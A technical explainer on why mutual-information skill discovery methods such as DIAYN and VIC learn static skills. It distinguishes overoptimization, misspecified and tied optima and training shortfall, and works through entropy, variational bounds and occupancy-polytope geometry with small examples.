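# Why mutual-information skill learning produces static skills: overoptimization or a misspecified optimum

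## How agents learn skills by maximizing mutual information

In unsupervised skill discovery, a branch of reinforcement learning, an agent learns a collection of different behaviours before anyone gives it a task. Reinforcement learning normally trains an agent by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward that encodes the task. Without a task, the agent needs some other reward. The most common choice is to label each behaviour and reward the agent more when the states it visits make the label easier to guess. In information-theoretic terms, the agent maximizes the mutual information between labels and states.

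Researchers hope these methods will teach an agent to walk, turn and jump, so that it learns later tasks faster. Instead, the agent often learns static skills, which are behaviours that are easy to tell apart but involve little movement. In *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) trained Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, with DIAYN, a well-known method of this kind. The robot learned to strike various poses on the spot but did not learn to walk. *Diversity Is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018), which introduced DIAYN, did report Ants that walk in curves, though none that walk in a straight line. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* (2025) still lists static skills as the usual outcome for the whole family of methods.

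### States, policies and skills

The standard model of an agent acting step by step is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, the next state doesn't depend on earlier ones. A full specification also includes a reward, which skill discovery ignores, and a discount factor γ below 1 that gives later steps less weight. For Ant, the state is a list of numbers describing the robot's body and motion (111 in the DIAYN experiments), and an action sets the forces at its joints.

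A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action a in each state s. Skill discovery uses a policy π(a|s,z) that also takes the label z as input. A skill is this policy with z fixed at one value, which makes it an ordinary policy. One neural network usually holds all the skills. The training program draws z from a distribution p(z), called the skill prior, and normally keeps it fixed for the whole episode.

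What an observer can learn from seeing single states depends on each skill's state occupancy: the share of time the skill spends in each state. One can average over an episode, or weight early steps more heavily, as Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, do with

$$\rho(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P_t(s),$$

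where P_t(s) is the probability of being in state s at time t and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. Occupancy throws away order. If one skill circles a block clockwise and another circles it anticlockwise at the same speed, and the state records only position, their occupancies can be identical, and no single state will reveal which skill is running.

### Mutual information, computed three ways

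Take a corridor with three cells and an agent that starts in the middle one. It has two skills, and the program picks each half the time. Skill 1 waits in the middle for half the episode, then steps left and stays there. Skill 2 waits just as long and steps right. Their occupancies are:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Skill 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Mean of the two | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

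Entropy measures uncertainty. For a random quantity X it is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x), and with logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit; N equally likely labels have log₂ N bits. The conditional entropy H(Z|S) is the uncertainty about the label Z that remains, on average, after an observer sees a state S. Mutual information is the difference:

$$I(S;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z\mid S).$$

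In the corridor, H(Z) is 1 bit. An observer who finds the agent in the left or right cell knows the skill for certain. The agent is in the middle cell half the time, and there the observer still has 1 bit of uncertainty. So H(Z|S) is 0.5 bits, and the mutual information is also 0.5 bits.

Mutual information is symmetric, so one can also start from the states:

$$I(S;Z) = H(S) - H(S\mid Z).$$

The mean occupancy (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) has an entropy of 1.5 bits. Each skill splits its time evenly between two cells, so its own occupancy has an entropy of 1 bit, and the difference is again 0.5 bits. *Explore, Discover and Learn* (Campos, Trott and colleagues, 2020) calls the version that starts from H(Z) the reverse form and the version that starts from H(S) the forward form. The two forms are equal, so any skill set that maximizes one also maximizes the other. The forward form makes the objective sound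 more like exploration, since it rewards skills that together visit many states while each one stays predictable.

A third way of writing the quantity uses the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution p is from another, q:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_s p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}.$$

It is zero when the distributions match and positive otherwise. Mutual information is the average divergence of each skill's occupancy from the mean occupancy:

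$$I(S;Z) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho(s\mid z)\,\|\,\rho(s))\big].$$

For skill 1, the left cell contributes ½ · log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 0.5 and the middle cell contributes nothing, because skill 1 occupies it exactly as often as the average over both skills. Skill 2 gives the same result by symmetry, so the average is again 0.5 bits. This form shows most clearly that the calculation depends only on probabilities. If the right-hand cell were a kilometre away and the occupancies stayed the same, the answer would still be 0.5 bits. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) attributes the limited movement of such skills to the fact that mutual information doesn't take distance into account.

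### The ceiling

Conditional entropy cannot be negative, so the reverse form gives an upper limit, I(S;Z) ≤ H(Z). With N equally likely skills the limit is log₂ N, which is 1 bit for two skills and about 5.6 bits for fifty. Skills reach the limit exactly when no two of them visit the same state, so that every visited state identifies the skill. The corridor agent would reach it if skill 1 spent all its counted time in the left cell and skill 2 spent all of its in the right. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues work out a larger case, a square grid where one skill wanders over the top half and the other over the bottom half. Each cell belongs to one skill, so the pair reaches the full 1 bit, provided the episodes are long enough for the starting position not to matter.

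The forward form shows that the mutual information also cannot exceed H(S), the entropy of the states. In a very small environment, this limit can be reached first. A room with three cells, for example, can distinguish at most three skills, even if there are a hundred labels. For a robot with over a hundred continuous state variables and fifty labels, H(Z) is the lower limit, and skills that already reach it cannot increase the mutual information by moving further.

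H(Z) depends on the skill prior. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) gives an example in which one skill always ends in state A and two others always end in state B, making those two duplicates. If the program draws all three skills equally often, the agent ends in A a third of the time and in B two thirds, and the mutual information between skill and final state is about 0.92 bits. Drawing the first skill half the time, and splitting the other half between the duplicates in any way, raises this to 1 bit.

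Maximizing mutual information over both the prior and the skills gives a channel capacity, the most information a sender could pass to a receiver. Here the label is the message and the state is the signal. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) uses its title as the name for this capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors later register. In the original definition, the agent commits to a sequence of actions in advance, whereas a skill can react to each state. The difference is large in a noisy world. In a 25-by-25 grid of four rooms where random pushes disturb the agent, Gregor and colleagues found that reacting agents could reliably reach the equivalent of about 46 different final states, while agents with fixed action sequences could reach fewer than 5. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra,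 Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) adopts the reactive version and applies it to whole trajectories.

### The training loop

None of these formulas can serve directly as a reward for Ant. The reverse form requires p(z|s), the true probability of each label given a state, and computing it would require the occupancy of every skill in every state. The usual remedy is to train a second neural network, the discriminator q(z|s), which takes a state and outputs a probability for each label. Training then repeats a short cycle:

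1. Draw a label z from the skill prior.
2. Run the policy π(a|s,z) for an episode and record the states.
3. Feed the recorded states to the discriminator and read off the probability q(z|s) that it gives to the true label.
4. Pay the agent r = log q(z|s) − log p(z).
5. Update the policy by reinforcement learning, so that it collects more of this reward, and update the discriminator by ordinary supervised learning, so that it gives the true label a higher probability next time.

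The policy and the discriminator are trained cooperatively. *Learning More Skills Through Optimistic Exploration* (Strouse, Baumli et al., 2021) compares this to a communication game in which the agent encodes the label in its movements and the discriminator decodes it.

Suppose there are fifty equally likely labels. If the discriminator assigns them all equal probability, the agent's reward is zero. If it is certain of the correct label, the reward is log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits, and if it assigns that label a probability of one half, the reward is one bit lower. The reward can also be negative. If the discriminator assigns the correct label a probability of 0.001, the reward is about −4.3 bits. Such penalties matter most in unfamiliar states, where the discriminator is untrained and makes mistakes.

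When the prior is uniform, the term −log p(z) adds the same constant to the reward whatever the agent does. The constant makes the reward positive as long as the discriminator does better than chance, so the agent has a reason to continue. Without it, the reward would never rise above zero, and an agent that could end its episode early, for instance by falling over, would do best to end it immediately.

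### What the loop maximizes

Averaged over labels and visited states, the reward is a lower bound on the mutual information. The derivation takes three lines. Start from the reverse form, then add and subtract log q(z|s):

$$\begin{aligned}
I(S;Z) &= H(Z) + \mathbb{E}[\log p(z\mid s)]\\
&= H(Z) + \mathbb{E}[\log q(z\mid s)] + \mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid s))\big]\\
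&\ge H(Z) + \mathbb{E}[\log q(z\mid s)] = \mathbb{E}[\log q(z\mid s) - \log p(z)].
\end{aligned}$$

The inequality holds because a KL divergence is never negative. The last expression is the mean reward, which researchers call the variational lower bound. "Variational" here means that an adjustable function q stands in for the unknown p. The gap between the bound and the true mutual information is the average KL divergence between the correct probabilities and the discriminator's, so it is zero when the discriminator is exactly right.

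In the corridor, suppose the discriminator correctly outputs fifty-fifty in the middle cell but gives the right label only 90% probability in the end cells, where it should be certain. The agent earns 0 bits in the middle and about 0.85 at the ends, a mean of 0.42, while the true mutual information is 0.5. The mean reward can rise from 0.42 to 0.5 if the discriminator improves, even if the skills stay the same. A rising training curve alone therefore doesn't show whether the skills are becoming more distinct or the discriminator is getting better at identifying skills that were already distinct. Similarly, a low score may reflect overlapping skills or a poor discriminator.

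It therefore helps to distinguish the exact optimum from what training produces. The exact optimum is the set of skills, together with the prior if that is free to vary, that maximizes the true I(S;Z), without estimation or training error. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) studies this optimum for DIAYN by using the true state probabilities in the objective, and does not claim that a learned discriminator would reach it.

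The forward form also has a lower bound, which uses a learned network q(s|z) to predict states from the label. When Campos and colleagues sorted the existing methods in 2020, DADS was the only one they found that used this form. DADS rewards the agent when the change from one state to the next is predictable given the label and hard to predict without it. The reverse form, in which a discriminator predicts the label from the state, was the standard choice then and is still the textbook account, as in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

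Bits are awkward to picture, so Strouse and colleagues convert the mean reward into an effective number of skills:

$$n_{\text{skills}} = 2^{\,\mathbb{E}[r]}.$$

Suppose an agent has 64 labels but its skills fall into 16 groups of four, where the four skills in a group behave identically and no two groups share a state. A perfect discriminator can identify the group but not the member within it, so it assigns each of the four a probability of 1/4. The mean reward is then 6 − 2 = 4 bits, and the effective number of skills is 2^4 = 16. The corridor agent's 0.5 bits correspond to about 1.4 skills. Because the mean reward is a lower bound, the count is too. It measures how many skills an observer can tell apart, not how much they differ. The DIAYN paper instead uses "effective number of skills" for the exponential of H(Z), which measures how evenly the program draws the labels. With fifty equally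 likely labels, that number is fifty even if all the skills are identical.

### VIC and DIAYN

The two algorithms that recur throughout this literature maximize slightly different quantities. In Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC), introduced by Gregor and colleagues, the discriminator receives the starting and final states of an episode, and the agent receives one reward at the end. The objective is therefore I(Z;S_T|S_0), the information that the final state S_T carries about the skill label Z given the starting state S_0. VIC can also learn the skill prior, drawing a label more often when it has earned a high reward. In a first test on a noisy grid, with thirty labels and a fixed uniform prior, the agent learned skills that led to about thirty different patches of the grid.

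DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need", shows the discriminator each state the agent visits and rewards the agent at every step. Its objective is I(S;Z), where S ranges over all the states visited. This gives the agent far more feedback, but it also changes the optimum.

Consider the corridor again. Under VIC the two skills are already perfect, because one always ends on the left and the other on the right, for a full 1 bit. Under DIAYN they score 0.5, since the time in the middle cell counts against them. More generally, suppose N equally likely skills spend the first k steps of a T-step episode in the same states and in the same proportions, then move off for good into separate territory. VIC's objective is at its ceiling whatever k is, while for DIAYN

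$$I(S;Z) = \left(1-\frac{k}{T}\right)\log_2 N.$$

VIC's objective does not depend on the route skills take to their final states, so skills can share a long route to an interesting place without lowering it. DIAYN's objective falls with every step that several skills share, and sharing a hundred steps out of a thousand lowers it by a tenth of its maximum. Claims about what the mutual-information optimum looks like can therefore depend on which objective is meant.

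Skills can still overlap despite this penalty. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues placed an agent in a narrow hallway that opened into a large room. The skills shared the hallway, where the discriminator could not tell them apart, and spread out once they reached the room. A reinforcement learner maximizes total reward over the episode, so it will accept some steps without reward if enough rewarded steps follow.

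DIAYN differs from VIC in two other ways. First, it fixes the prior, usually to a uniform one. In theory, optimizing the prior can only raise the mutual information, as the example with the duplicated skill showed. In training, however, the program drew the more distinct skills more often, so only those skills were trained enough to improve, and the learned prior soon settled on a handful of skills. In DIAYN's experiments on standard control tasks, learning the prior instead of fixing it cut the exponential of H(Z) roughly tenfold.

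The other change is a bonus for acting randomly. DIAYN's full objective is

$$I(S;Z) + H(A\mid S) - I(A;Z\mid S) = H(Z) - H(Z\mid S) + H(A\mid S,Z),$$

where A is the action. The two sides agree because I(A;Z|S) equals H(A|S) − H(A|S,Z), so H(A|S) cancels. The extra term H(A|S,Z) is the randomness of each skill's own actions, and the experiments gave it a weight of 0.1. Its purpose was to prevent the trouble with static skills. The DIAYN team saw that a slight difference in states is enough to make two skills distinguishable, and they reasoned that skills which act randomly and still stay recognizable must keep well apart, or else their random actions would carry them into each other's states. How well this works depends on the weight. On a simulated point moving in a box, more randomness spread the skills over more of the space up to a point, after which the discriminator could no longer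 tell them apart.

Later papers use these names more loosely. Campos and colleagues test a "variant of VIC" that has a fixed prior and uses every state, which is DIAYN without the randomness bonus. Park, Choi and colleagues trained their posing Ants with a continuous version of DIAYN. Its label is a point z in the plane, drawn from a normal distribution, and its discriminator outputs a predicted point μ(s). If q is a normal distribution of fixed width, the reward is −½‖z − μ(s)‖² plus a constant, so the agent does best when the discriminator can predict z exactly from the robot's state.

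## Four explanations of static skills and how to tell them apart

Researchers disagree about why Ant learns static poses, sometimes even within one paper. Park and colleagues write that mutual-information objectives usually "prefer static skills to dynamic ones", which implies that the maximum itself favors static skills. They also write that the objective has infinitely many maxima and that training settles on whichever is easiest to reach, which would mean that more dynamic skills could have scored just as well. In an appendix, they report that DIAYN's skills became less useful for a hurdle race as training went on, which sounds like overoptimization of a useful proxy. Campos and colleagues blame the way existing algorithms optimize the objective, not the objective itself. These explanations call for different fixes, so it helps to state them precisely enough that an experiment could tell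 them apart.

### Two proxies

Training raises a variational lower bound, B, as a proxy for the true mutual information, M. M is itself a proxy for usefulness, U, however the designer defines it. Training on B may leave M low, or M may end up high while U stays low.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes the same two gaps for machine learning in general. A trained model falls short of the best possible score on its objective because of three errors that add up: the network cannot represent the best solution (approximation error), the training data are only a sample (estimation error), and the algorithm stops before it finds the best network for those data (optimization error). A model free of all three errors would still maximize the written objective, which only approximates what the developer intended. Skill discovery adds another source of error on the B side,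 because the discriminator that sets the reward is still learning. Maier and colleagues argue that neither gap ever closes completely in practice, so a gap can explain static skills only if it is large enough to keep a robot standing on the spot.

B never exceeds M, provided it is measured on fresh episodes from the current skills. It therefore can't overstate M in the way that, in many accounts of reward hacking, a learned reward model gives high scores to outputs that don't deserve them. With fifty equally likely labels, M is at most about 5.6 bits, so a B of 5.5 bits means M is between 5.5 and 5.6, while a B of 2 bits means only that M is between 2 and 5.6. B can rise while M falls if the discriminator improves faster than the skills deteriorate.

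*Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (2026) lists "redundant or locally confined skills" as the reported failure of these methods in high-dimensional state spaces. These are two separate problems, because redundant skills visit the same states and so lower M, whereas skills confined to one small region can still have the highest possible M.

### What the skills are for

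Nobody can call M a bad proxy for U without saying what U is. The literature has at least four goals in mind.

State coverage is the simplest measure. Le Tolguenec, Teichteil-Konigsbuch and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures*, want a set of skills to cover as much of the state space as possible while staying distinguishable. Coverage can be counted in different ways. Park and colleagues divide the floor in Ant into one-by-one squares and count how many the robot enters over 200 sampled trajectories. Fifty poses on one square score 1, although they occupy fifty different regions of the full state space. Strouse and colleagues also track "lifetime" coverage, the states an agent visits over all of training, which can be high even if the final skills are static.

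A more demanding goal is to have, for every reward function, a skill that is optimal for it. Eysenbach and colleagues, in their geometric analysis of skill learning, call this a very natural notion of optimality. For rewards r(s) that depend only on the state, it requires

$$\max_z \sum_s \rho(s\mid z)\,r(s) = \max_\pi \sum_s \rho^\pi(s)\,r(s)\quad\text{for every } r.$$

The left side is the return of the best skill, and the right side is the return of the best policy of any kind. An agent with such a set would only have to search through its skills when given a task, without any further learning.

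The same analysis also considers worst-case regret after adaptation, where regret is the return of the best policy minus the return the agent gets. The agent starts from the mean state occupancy of its skills and adapts to the new reward, with a penalty equal to the KL divergence of its new occupancy from the starting one. The designer judges the skills by the reward function for which regret plus penalty is highest. This objective treats the skills as a starting point for learning, so it depends on their mean occupancy, not on what any one skill can do.

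Finally, most experiments report some form of average return on later tasks. This average depends on which tasks are included and how often each one comes up. Park and colleagues' Ant tests include reaching a random point up to 50 units away along each axis and turning on the spot to a random angle. A robot that could only spin would fail the first test but might do well on the second. Strouse and colleagues record the score in Atari games while the agent switches between its skills at random.

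These goals can rank the same skills differently. Le Tolguenec and colleagues draw a maze with two sets of four equally likely skills. In the first set, each skill occupies a single cell. In the second, each skill splits its time evenly between two cells. No two skills in a set share a cell, so M is 2 bits for both sets, but the second set covers twice as many cells. To add tasks to this example, suppose the maze has 20 cells, any of which may be the goal with equal probability, and the agent's return is the share of time it spends in the goal cell. The agent uses its best skill for each task, and we ignore travel time, as in the original example.

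| | One cell per skill | Two cells per skill |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Cells covered | 4 | 8 |
| Goal cells with an optimal skill | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Average return | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Return for the worst goal cell | 0 | 0 |

The two-cell skills are better for coverage, but only the one-cell skills are optimal for any of these tasks, because a two-cell skill spends half its time away from the goal. Average return is the same for both sets. In the worst case, the goal is a cell that no skill visits, and adaptation would not help because the KL penalty for moving to an unvisited cell is infinite.

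Whether mutual information is misspecified therefore depends on the choice of U. Eysenbach and colleagues prove two results about the same optimum when the skill prior is free to vary. Its skills do not, in general, include an optimal one for every reward, but their mean occupancy achieves the lowest possible worst-case regret under the adaptation rule above. A designer who wanted fifty stable postures would count the posing Ants as a success. Complaints about static skills usually assume that U measures coverage of positions, or return on tasks that require travel.

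### The four definitions

Let σ be a skill set and M* the highest mutual information that any skill set can reach for a fixed number of labels and a fixed skill prior. Training produces a sequence of skill sets ending at σ_T.

**Overoptimization** means that U rises and then falls along this sequence while M keeps rising. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use essentially this definition for ordinary reward functions. They rescale returns to run from 0 to 1 and measure how far the true return at the end of the path falls below the best true return along it. The initial rise matters because if U falls from the first step, optimizing the proxy never moved the agent towards the goal, and stopping sooner only reduces the loss.

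*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) includes an example in which a language model gives one of three answers, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The scores are a decent guide at first because the third answer, which is overrated, is rare. If each probability is multiplied by exp(β × score) and the results are rescaled to sum to one, the mean score keeps rising as β increases from zero. Mean quality rises from 0.74 to about 0.86 as the second answer disappears, then falls towards 0.4 as the third takes over.

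A **misspecified optimum** means that every σ with M(σ) = M* has low U compared with the best U that any skill set could achieve. This definition concerns only the maximizers of M. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses the word more broadly, calling a proxy misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the ordering of options under the true objective. One badly ordered pair is enough, and the maze already contains one when the goal is coverage. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) raises a similar problem with the term "hackable", which applies when a proxy ranks some worse policy above a better one. A proxy can meet that condition whether or not optimizing it produces a good policy.

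A **tied optimum** means that some maximizers of M have high U and others have low U. The maze is an example if U is coverage. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) describes a tie when it attributes static skills to the lack of any incentive to explore further. Lacking an incentive to move is different from having an incentive to stay still, although papers often conflate the two. A tie doesn't fully explain static skills, because something else must make training pick the static maximizers. Park and colleagues attribute this to static maximizers being easy to learn.

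A **training shortfall** means M(σ_T) is far below M*. In a four-room grid world, Strouse and colleagues gave an agent 128 labels and episodes long enough to end in any of 103 cells. Without an exploration bonus, it learned fewer than 30 effective skills.

One can write the total loss in U as a sum. Let U_max be the best value of U that any skill set achieves and U_hi the best value among the maximizers of M. Suppose that with unlimited training the agent would end at some maximizer of M, and call its value U_∞. Then

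$$U_{\max}-U(\sigma_T)=\underbrace{(U_{\max}-U_{\text{hi}})}_{\text{misspecified optimum}}+\underbrace{(U_{\text{hi}}-U_\infty)}_{\text{poor choice among ties}}+\underbrace{(U_\infty-U(\sigma_T))}_{\text{unfinished training}}.$$

The term for unfinished training is the only one that can be negative. When it is negative, the current skills are better than those that unlimited training would produce.

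### How the explanations fit together

For a given U and a given standard of what counts as low, an optimum cannot be both misspecified and tied, but other combinations of the explanations are possible. A late fall in U implies that a better skill set existed earlier in training, but not whether a good maximizer exists. If training then reaches M* with U still below its earlier peak, at least one maximizer is worse than a skill set with lower M, so the optimum is misspecified or tied. Overoptimization therefore doesn't really compete with those two explanations, but adds a claim about how U changes during training.

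The inference does not run backwards, because U can climb steadily to a low plateau. Take a corridor of 101 cells with the agent starting in the middle, two equally likely skills, long episodes, and coverage as the goal. Suppose training ends with one skill standing a cell to the left of the start and the other a cell to the right. The skills share only the opening step, so M is almost 1 bit, and together they cover 3 cells. Here are three possible histories:

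- The untrained agent stood still. Coverage went from 1 to 3 and never fell.
- The untrained agent wandered at random over 20 cells. Coverage fell from 20 to 3.
- The agent began by standing still, then learned to drift left or right over 40 cells with some overlap, and later settled beside the start. Coverage went from 1 to 40 to 3.

All three histories end with identical skills, but only the last is overoptimization. In every case, the optimum is tied. Two skills that immediately leave to patrol the left and right halves of the corridor have exactly the same M as the final skills, and together they cover the whole corridor.

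A misspecified optimum can go unnoticed in the same way. In the example with three answers, suppose the model had started by giving the overrated answer 98% of the time. Mean quality would begin at about 0.41 and drift to 0.40, with no peak and hardly any fall, even though the top-scoring answer is just as bad as before. Overoptimization depends on where the path begins and how it proceeds, whereas misspecification depends only on M and U.

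The phrase "Goodhart's law" blurs this distinction. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, separate a weak form, in which over-optimizing a measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, define these outcomes by averaging the goal's value over all options whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, then raising the threshold. In the weak form, the average stays below some level short of the goal's maximum, and in the strong form, it falls to the goal's minimum. A low plateau counts as weak Goodhart even if U never declined. Averaging also hides differences in the goal's value among options that tie on the proxy. If half the maximizers cover 4 cells and half cover 8, the average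 is 6, the same as if every maximizer covered 6.

If training leaves M far below M*, the learned skills are weak evidence about what skills at the optimum look like. Many criticisms of the objective rest on pictures of trained skills, but those pictures support the criticisms only alongside evidence that M was near its maximum. The claim that the optimum is misspecified is easier to refute, because one skill set with M = M* and high U is enough, even a handwritten one.

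### What each explanation predicts

Four interventions help to separate the explanations. The table gives the effect one should expect if that explanation alone accounts for the static skills.

| | Stop earlier | Optimize M better | Add skills | Change the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overoptimization | U is higher than at the end | U falls further | No firm prediction, since the path changes | The late fall disappears if the new objective tracks U |
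| Misspecified optimum | Helps only if U peaked on the way | U settles at a low level in every run | U stays low if the larger optimum is also misspecified | U can become high, but only with M below M* |
| Tied optimum | No consistent effect | No consistent effect; U varies with the starting point and algorithm | Helps once nearby states run out | U can become high with M still at M* |
| Training shortfall | No gain | U rises | The effective number of skills barely grows | Helps if the new reward is easier to optimize |

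Stopping early is the most direct test of overoptimization, but it requires measuring U during training. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a proxy can carry arbitrarily little information about the true reward and still let a sufficiently limited agent improve on the status quo. This establishes that such proxies exist, but not that mutual information is one of them. The same analysis shows that a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an enormous amount of information. Stopping while U is still rising also loses true reward. The cautious stopping rule that Karwowski and colleagues tested prevented every late fall in true reward, but lost between 10% and 44% of that reward on average, depending on the environment.

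Optimizing M better means bringing training closer to M* without changing the maximum. The exploration bonus that Strouse and colleagues add is a fair example, because it fades as the discriminator gathers data. Such methods cannot help once M reaches its maximum. *SCALAR* (2026) notes that mutual-information objectives can saturate once a classifier separates the skills perfectly, often leaving behaviours that differ only subtly.

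Adding skills raises the maximum mutual information, log₂ N, but how much this matters depends on the size of the state space. *CIC* (2022), which argues for larger skill spaces, considers a 10-by-10 grid. Four skills can reach the maximum by occupying the four cells nearest the agent, while a hundred can reach it only if each occupies a different cell. The hundred skills then cover the whole grid, but *CIC* counts this as a failure too, because the agent has only memorized the grid. Ant's legs have eight joint angles, so a great many skills can be told apart by pose without the robot walking anywhere. Eysenbach and colleagues show that, in general, no number of skills is enough to include an optimal one for every reward.

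Changing the objective is the most popular fix, and its results are the hardest to interpret. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) describes a class of methods that replace mutual information with the Wasserstein distance, which takes into account how far apart states are. If such a method produces skills that travel, any of the four explanations could still be true of the old skills. Measuring M for the new skills helps rule some of them out. If M equals M* for the new skills, the old optimum was not misspecified. If M was much lower for the old skills than for the new ones, training had failed to maximize it.

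It is also not always easy to tell a new objective from a better optimizer. Campos and colleagues keep the mutual information but fix in advance the distribution of states that the skills should cover, usually a uniform one. When they restricted this distribution to the right-hand side of a maze, the agent learned skills only there. Good coverage from their method could therefore mean that it optimizes M better, or that the chosen distribution selects among solutions with equal M.

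## Which policies the exact optimum selects

Whether the optimum is misspecified or tied depends only on the exact optimum, so one can study it without training anything. Eysenbach and colleagues did much of this work for environments with finitely many states. They asked which policies receive any probability at the optimum when the skill prior is free to vary and labels are plentiful. They treated each policy as a point in space and worked out where the policies selected at the maximum lie.

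### Policies as points, rewards as directions

A policy's state occupancy is a list of |S| non-negative numbers that add up to one, where |S| is the number of states. With three states, these lists form a triangle, and each corner represents an agent that spends all its time in one state. Usually the agent can reach only part of the triangle. For example, an agent that has to cross the middle of a corridor to get to the end can't spend all its time at the end.

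To describe the reachable part, let x(s,a) be the share of time the agent spends in state s taking action a, p₀ the distribution over starting states and P the transition probabilities. Time has to balance:

$$\sum_{a'} x(s',a') = (1-\gamma)\,p_0(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,x(s,a),\qquad x(s,a)\ge 0.$$

The left side is the time spent in s′. The right side is how often the agent arrives there, either by starting in s′ or by moving into it. These conditions are linear, so their solutions form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Summing x(s,a) over actions gives the state occupancies, which also form a convex polytope. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) briefly proves this last step for long-run state distributions.

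There is also a direct way to see the convexity. Take two policies and toss a coin at the start of each episode to decide which one to follow. If the coin picks policy 1 with probability λ, the resulting occupancy is λρ₁ + (1 − λ)ρ₂. The agent doesn't even have to remember the coin. An ordinary policy has the same occupancy if, in each state s, it copies policy 1 with probability

$$\lambda(s)=\frac{\lambda\rho_1(s)}{\lambda\rho_1(s)+(1-\lambda)\rho_2(s)},$$

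which is how confident an observer who saw the agent in s would be that the coin had picked policy 1.

The vertices of the polytope are the points that are not mixtures of other reachable points. A lemma in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that when occupancy is measured over both states and actions, the vertices are exactly the occupancies of deterministic policies. When it is measured over states alone, there can be fewer vertices. A deterministic policy can still produce each one, but some deterministic policies produce occupancies that are not vertices. For example, an agent that moves back and forth between two neighbouring cells follows a deterministic policy, but its state occupancy is a mixture of those from staying in each cell.

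For a reward r(s) that depends only on the state, the return Σρ(s)r(s) is the inner product of the occupancy with the reward. A reward is therefore a direction, and the best policy is the reachable point farthest in that direction. On a solid with flat faces, some vertex is always among the farthest points. Conversely, every vertex is farthest in some direction, so it is optimal for some reward.

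Eysenbach and colleagues conclude that every skill at the optimum is optimal for some task. This guarantee is weak because the theorem allows any reward, including rewards that no designer would ever use. Suppose an agent stands in its starting cell for the whole episode. Its occupancy is 1 for that cell and 0 everywhere else. The occupancies of two other policies could average to this only if both policies also never left the cell, so standing still is a vertex. It is optimal for a reward of one point per step in the starting cell. Similarly, a robot that moves into a crouch as fast as it can and holds it is optimal when the reward is for crouching. A skill set made up entirely of poses can therefore satisfy the theorem.

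### Why the chosen skills are vertices

If a skill's occupancy is a mixture, λp₁ + (1 − λ)p₂, of two different reachable occupancies, splitting the skill in two raises the mutual information I(S;Z) = H(S) − H(S|Z). If the original skill has probability w, the new skills have occupancies p₁ and p₂, with probabilities λw and (1 − λ)w. The split leaves the mean occupancy unchanged, and therefore H(S) too. But it lowers H(S|Z), because a mixture of two different distributions has higher entropy than the two have on average. Any skill set that contains a non-vertex can be improved in this way, so the exact optimum contains only vertices. Equivalently, KL divergence from a fixed mean is strictly convex, so a mixture of two occupancies is closer to the mean than the two are on average.

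The argument requires an extra label and a free prior. The two-cell skills in the maze of Le Tolguenec and colleagues are not vertices, since the agent could stay in either cell, but they reach the maximum for four labels. With eight labels, splitting each skill into its two cells would raise the score to 3 bits. *VendiRL* (2025) describes how, in practice, skills may dither in regions where an observer can already tell them apart if the designer sets too few skills.

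### Why they are equally far from the mean

Write D(z) for the KL divergence of skill z's occupancy from the mean occupancy. If the program takes a small amount of probability ε away from skill j and gives it to skill i, the mutual information changes by about ε(D(i) − D(j)). So it pays to move probability towards whichever policy is farther from the mean. At the maximum, no such move can help, which means that every skill in use has the same divergence and no reachable policy has a larger one. Since mutual information is the average of these divergences, their common value is the maximum I* itself:

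$$D(z)=I^*\ \text{ if } p(z)>0,\qquad D(z)\le I^*\ \text{ for every reachable policy}.$$

The chosen skills all have the same KL divergence from the mean occupancy, just as points on the surface of a ball are all the same distance from its centre.

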